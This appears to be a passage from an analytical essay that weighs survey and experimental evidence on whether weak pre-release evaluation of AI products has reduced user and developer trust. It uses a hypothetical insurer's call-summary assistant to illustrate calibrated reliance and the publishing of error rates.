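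The 19-point fall may reflect a different set of companies answering in August, because each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies that deploy agents, and July's had 108 in total. If these were random samples, the fall would have a margin of error of at least 12 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

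The fall is more convincing because final decision-makers on AI purchases made up more of the August sample (53%) than of July's (44%). They were more permissive than respondents as a whole in July, so their larger share in August should have raised the overall figure. Among decision-makers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%. The two groups could still have differed in industry, company size or the kinds of agents they run.

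In an earlier survey in June, 66% of 157 respondents allowed or planned unreviewed changes, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*. That percentage covers all respondents, including any whose companies had no agents, so the comparable August figure is 47%, not 56%.

Plumb's question was about permission, which is closer to reliance than to trust, although its headline uses the word "trusting". A manager might think her company's agents are reliable and still require approval because a regulator expects it. Answers to VentureBeat's question about trust itself moved in the opposite direction for at least part of the period, with the share that fully trusted automated evaluation rising from 5% in June to 13% in July.

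Other surveys of managers are weaker evidence still. Fortune (2025) describes a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which 43% trusted AI agents with only limited or routine tasks. Its sponsors, Amazon Web Services and the automation software company Workato, could benefit from persuading managers that agents need better controls. A single survey also can't show that trust has fallen.

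Together, the surveys indicate that developers' trust fell between 2024 and 2025, and that the public's has probably fallen since 2022. They don't show a general collapse, and AI use has kept rising throughout.

### From weak evaluation to lost trust

The claim that weak evaluation has reduced trust has four steps: companies evaluate their products poorly, faults reach users as a result, users notice the faults, and they trust the products less because of them.

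The evidence for the first step is good, at least for many companies. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set, and few of the startups in *AlphaEval* had structured test data. Checks after release are often just as limited. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of companies monitored only whether their agents were running, while 23% monitored whether the answers were right.

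The second step is hard to establish. In August, 61% of companies that test before release told VentureBeat that an AI feature had passed their tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past year. The June figure was 50% of all respondents, or about 54% of those that ran tests. The rise from 54% to 61% could easily be chance.

These figures show that testing misses faults, but even good testing misses some. Counting companies with at least one failure also makes those that release the most look worse. In June, companies with 2,500 or more employees were slightly more likely than smaller ones to report such a failure (54% against 48%), perhaps only because they release more features. Comparing the failure rate per feature at companies with careful and careless evaluation would give better evidence, but VentureBeat's surveys don't do this. Individual cases such as Deloitte's invented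 sources show that a missing review can let a fault through, but not how often this happens.

Whether users notice the faults depends on the product. Developers often do, because faulty code fails when they run it. Their main complaint in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey was answers that were almost right. The insurer's handlers would notice far fewer faults. Suppose a handler reads 20 summaries a day and replays one of the calls at random. If 12.5% of the summaries are unacceptable, she acts on two or three bad ones a day but discovers only about one every eight days.

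Fluent writing can also hide mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Unnoticed mistakes can do a great deal of harm without lowering trust.

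Experiments support the fourth step. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do in their degrees. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

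Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach studied the same problem in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). Their participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants the model was very accurate and others it was less accurate. People followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but the accuracy they later observed also affected their trust and could change how much the stated figure mattered.

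Dhuliawala and colleagues studied how trust changes over a series of answers in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw how confident an AI system was in each answer, then bet money on whether the answer was right. A few confident but wrong answers damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. Language models often state errors fluently and confidently, so this result probably applies to them too.

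Expectations seem to matter too. Morabito and colleagues linked changes in people's ratings of a language model to whether it had met their expectations, so an error probably reduces trust more when people didn't expect one. A handler who has been told to expect one bad summary in eight may lose little trust when she finds one.

Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions after a failure. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that in July, companies that had seen a tested feature fail in front of customers trusted automated evaluation less than other companies did. Yet they were giving their agents more autonomy, and doing it faster. The failures may not have caused this, although Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the same survey, presents it as a reckless reaction to them. Companies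 that use agents heavily have more opportunities to fail and are also more likely to want automatic releases. Only about 53 companies in the sample had experienced such a failure, too few to tell which explanation is right.

The first and last steps are therefore well supported, although the evidence for the last comes mainly from experiments with small stakes. The second and third are plausible inferences for products in general, and the evidence for them is stronger for coding tools. None of these studies measures the quality of a company's evaluation and then follows its users' trust, so the complete chain remains a hypothesis.

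The insurer could test it on a small scale by randomly assigning half its teams of handlers to receive each new version of the assistant after the usual quick check, and the other half to receive it only after a full review and any repairs. After six months it would compare how many faulty summaries reached each group, how many the handlers noticed, how much they said they trusted the assistant and how often they replayed calls. If the reviewed versions had fewer faults but both groups trusted the assistant equally, the third or fourth step in the chain would have failed. To protect customers, the insurer would need someone to check every summary in both groups before it affected a payment.

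### Other explanations

Trust could have fallen even if every company evaluated its products well. Inflated promises are a strong candidate for the cause, since they raise expectations. A true acceptance rate of 87.5% will disappoint the insurer's handlers if they were told that the assistant is nearly perfect, but it may impress them if the summaries were described as rough drafts. This explanation overlaps with weak evaluation, because a company that hasn't measured its error rate can't make an accurate promise. But a company can measure the rate carefully and still let its marketing department ignore it.

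Fear for jobs seems to explain little of the fall in trust among developers. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reports that 64% saw no threat to their jobs from AI in 2025, compared with 68% in 2024. That four-point change is small beside the ten-point fall in trust. Among people learning to code, the share who felt threatened stayed at 15.0% while trust fell from 49.1% to 37.4%. Job fears may matter more to the public, and a person who resents a technology could easily rate it as less trustworthy. Job fears may also have grown since 2025.

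Privacy is a separate reason for distrust. In the 2025 survey, 87% of developers were concerned about the accuracy of AI agents and 81% about the security and privacy of data. Perfectly accurate summaries wouldn't reassure a customer who objects to the insurer sending a recording of her injury to another company's model. However, privacy worries could explain the fall in trust only if they had grown, and figures from a single year don't show whether they did.

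Some faults come from the limits of the technology. With better evaluation, the insurer could learn that its assistant confuses dates when two people speak at once, but that wouldn't fix the problem. A company that knows about a limit can avoid using the product for cases it handles badly, or decide not to release it. If the company releases it anyway, the decision is to blame, as it was when OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Technical limits and weak evaluation are not fully separate explanations, because a company can use evaluation to reduce how often users meet faults that engineers can't yet remove.

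News coverage could lower trust among people who have never encountered a fault. Pew's figures fit this possibility, since concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and constantly in the news, and then levelled off. If people's own experience of faults had been the main cause, concern should probably have kept rising as more of them used the products. The timing is only suggestive, because much else changed in 2023. Weak evaluation can also contribute to the coverage, since some stories are about failures that testing missed, such as Apple's false headlines.

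Plumb rules out an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the cause of the fall among VentureBeat's respondents. The essay, which called for slower AI development, came out on 12 September, after the August survey. Plumb adds that the data don't establish what made the companies more cautious.

Differences between countries are another reason to doubt any single explanation. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* reports that 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 41% in Ukraine and 31% in Italy. Developers in all three countries use many of the same products, which went through the same evaluation before release, so the gap must come largely from something else, such as the work they do, their hopes for the technology or how people in each country answer surveys. Because of this gap, the overall figure could fall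 just because fewer Indian developers took part.

Inflated promises and visible errors together probably best explain the fall in trust among developers, whose main complaint is output that looks right but isn't. For the public, the evidence is too thin to rank the explanations.

### When less trust is an improvement

A fall in trust is bad only if the system deserved the trust it lost. If the insurer's handlers believed that 99% of the summaries were acceptable, then learned from experience that the true figure was 87.5%, they would trust the system less because they judged it more accurately.

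The insurer needs handlers' trust to vary with the risk of error. Of the original 200 summaries, 25 were unacceptable. A handler who trusts every summary acts on all 25 bad ones, while one who trusts none replays all 200 calls, which takes 20 hours at six minutes each, so the assistant saves her no time. Suppose a third handler replays only the 40 calls in which a date or an injury could change the outcome, and those include 18 of the bad summaries. She spends four hours and acts on seven bad ones. She uses the assistant best of the three, though in a survey she might say that she trusts it less than the first handler does.

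Developers increasingly describe relying on AI where they can catch its mistakes. The most common answer in the 2026 survey was that they trust output that is easy to verify. Stack Overflow also reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Some of the fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 may have come from developers learning to limit their reliance in this way.

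But trust may not settle at the right level. Many of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's participants gave up a model that was better than the human alternative, which reduced their chances of a bonus. If handlers abandon the assistant after one bad summary and go back to writing notes that contain more errors than its summaries, customers will be worse off. People can also remain overconfident in a system. In the skin diagnosis study, laypeople's accuracy fell when the AI gave them bad advice.

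Trust surveys don't measure whether systems deserve trust, so they can't show whether a fall in trust is a healthy correction or an overreaction. A company can measure this for its own product. The insurer could record how often handlers act on summaries that later prove wrong, and how often they replay calls whose summaries were fine. If the first number falls without a large rise in the second, the handlers' trust is becoming more accurate, whatever they say in a survey.

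### Publishing evaluation results

If people trust AI products too much or too little because they don't know how well the products work, companies could publish what they have measured. Yin and colleagues' experiment suggests that a stated accuracy affects trust, but it can raise or lower it. If the insurer announced that 87.5% of its summaries were acceptable, handlers who had expected 95% would probably trust the assistant less, and those who had expected 70% would trust it more. Once they started finding errors themselves, that experience would also affect their trust.

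Survey evidence on openness is only indirect. Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, an account of the KPMG and Melbourne research, reports that people are more likely to trust AI systems when they understand how AI works. This is a correlation, so understanding may increase trust, or people who already like AI may be more inclined to learn about it. People can also understand how AI works in general without knowing how often a particular product is wrong.

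Information about each answer may be more useful than an overall score. When Steyvers and colleagues changed a model's explanations to reflect its actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their trust was better informed, but it was not higher for every answer. Developers also want evidence they can check. In the 2026 survey, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for an AI answer to cite its sources, including 14% who chose only "somewhat important". Stack Overflow has an interest in this result because AI products use its answers without always giving credit. Citations also help only if people open them, as the Deloitte case showed.

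An overall score can mislead. In the earlier example of sampling by risk, 12.5% of all summaries were unacceptable, but the rate was 35% for calls about injuries and 10% for the rest. A handler who knew only the overall rate would trust the injury summaries far too much, so the insurer should publish the rate for each kind of call, with its margin of error and a plain description of what counted as unacceptable.

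Companies have little reason to publish results like these voluntarily, and many probably won't, since Reiter observes that they tend to release only flattering evaluations. Selective publication could raise trust without making it better informed. Between June and July, the share of VentureBeat's respondents who fully trusted automated evaluation more than doubled, while the share reporting that a tested feature had failed in front of customers went from 50% to 49%.
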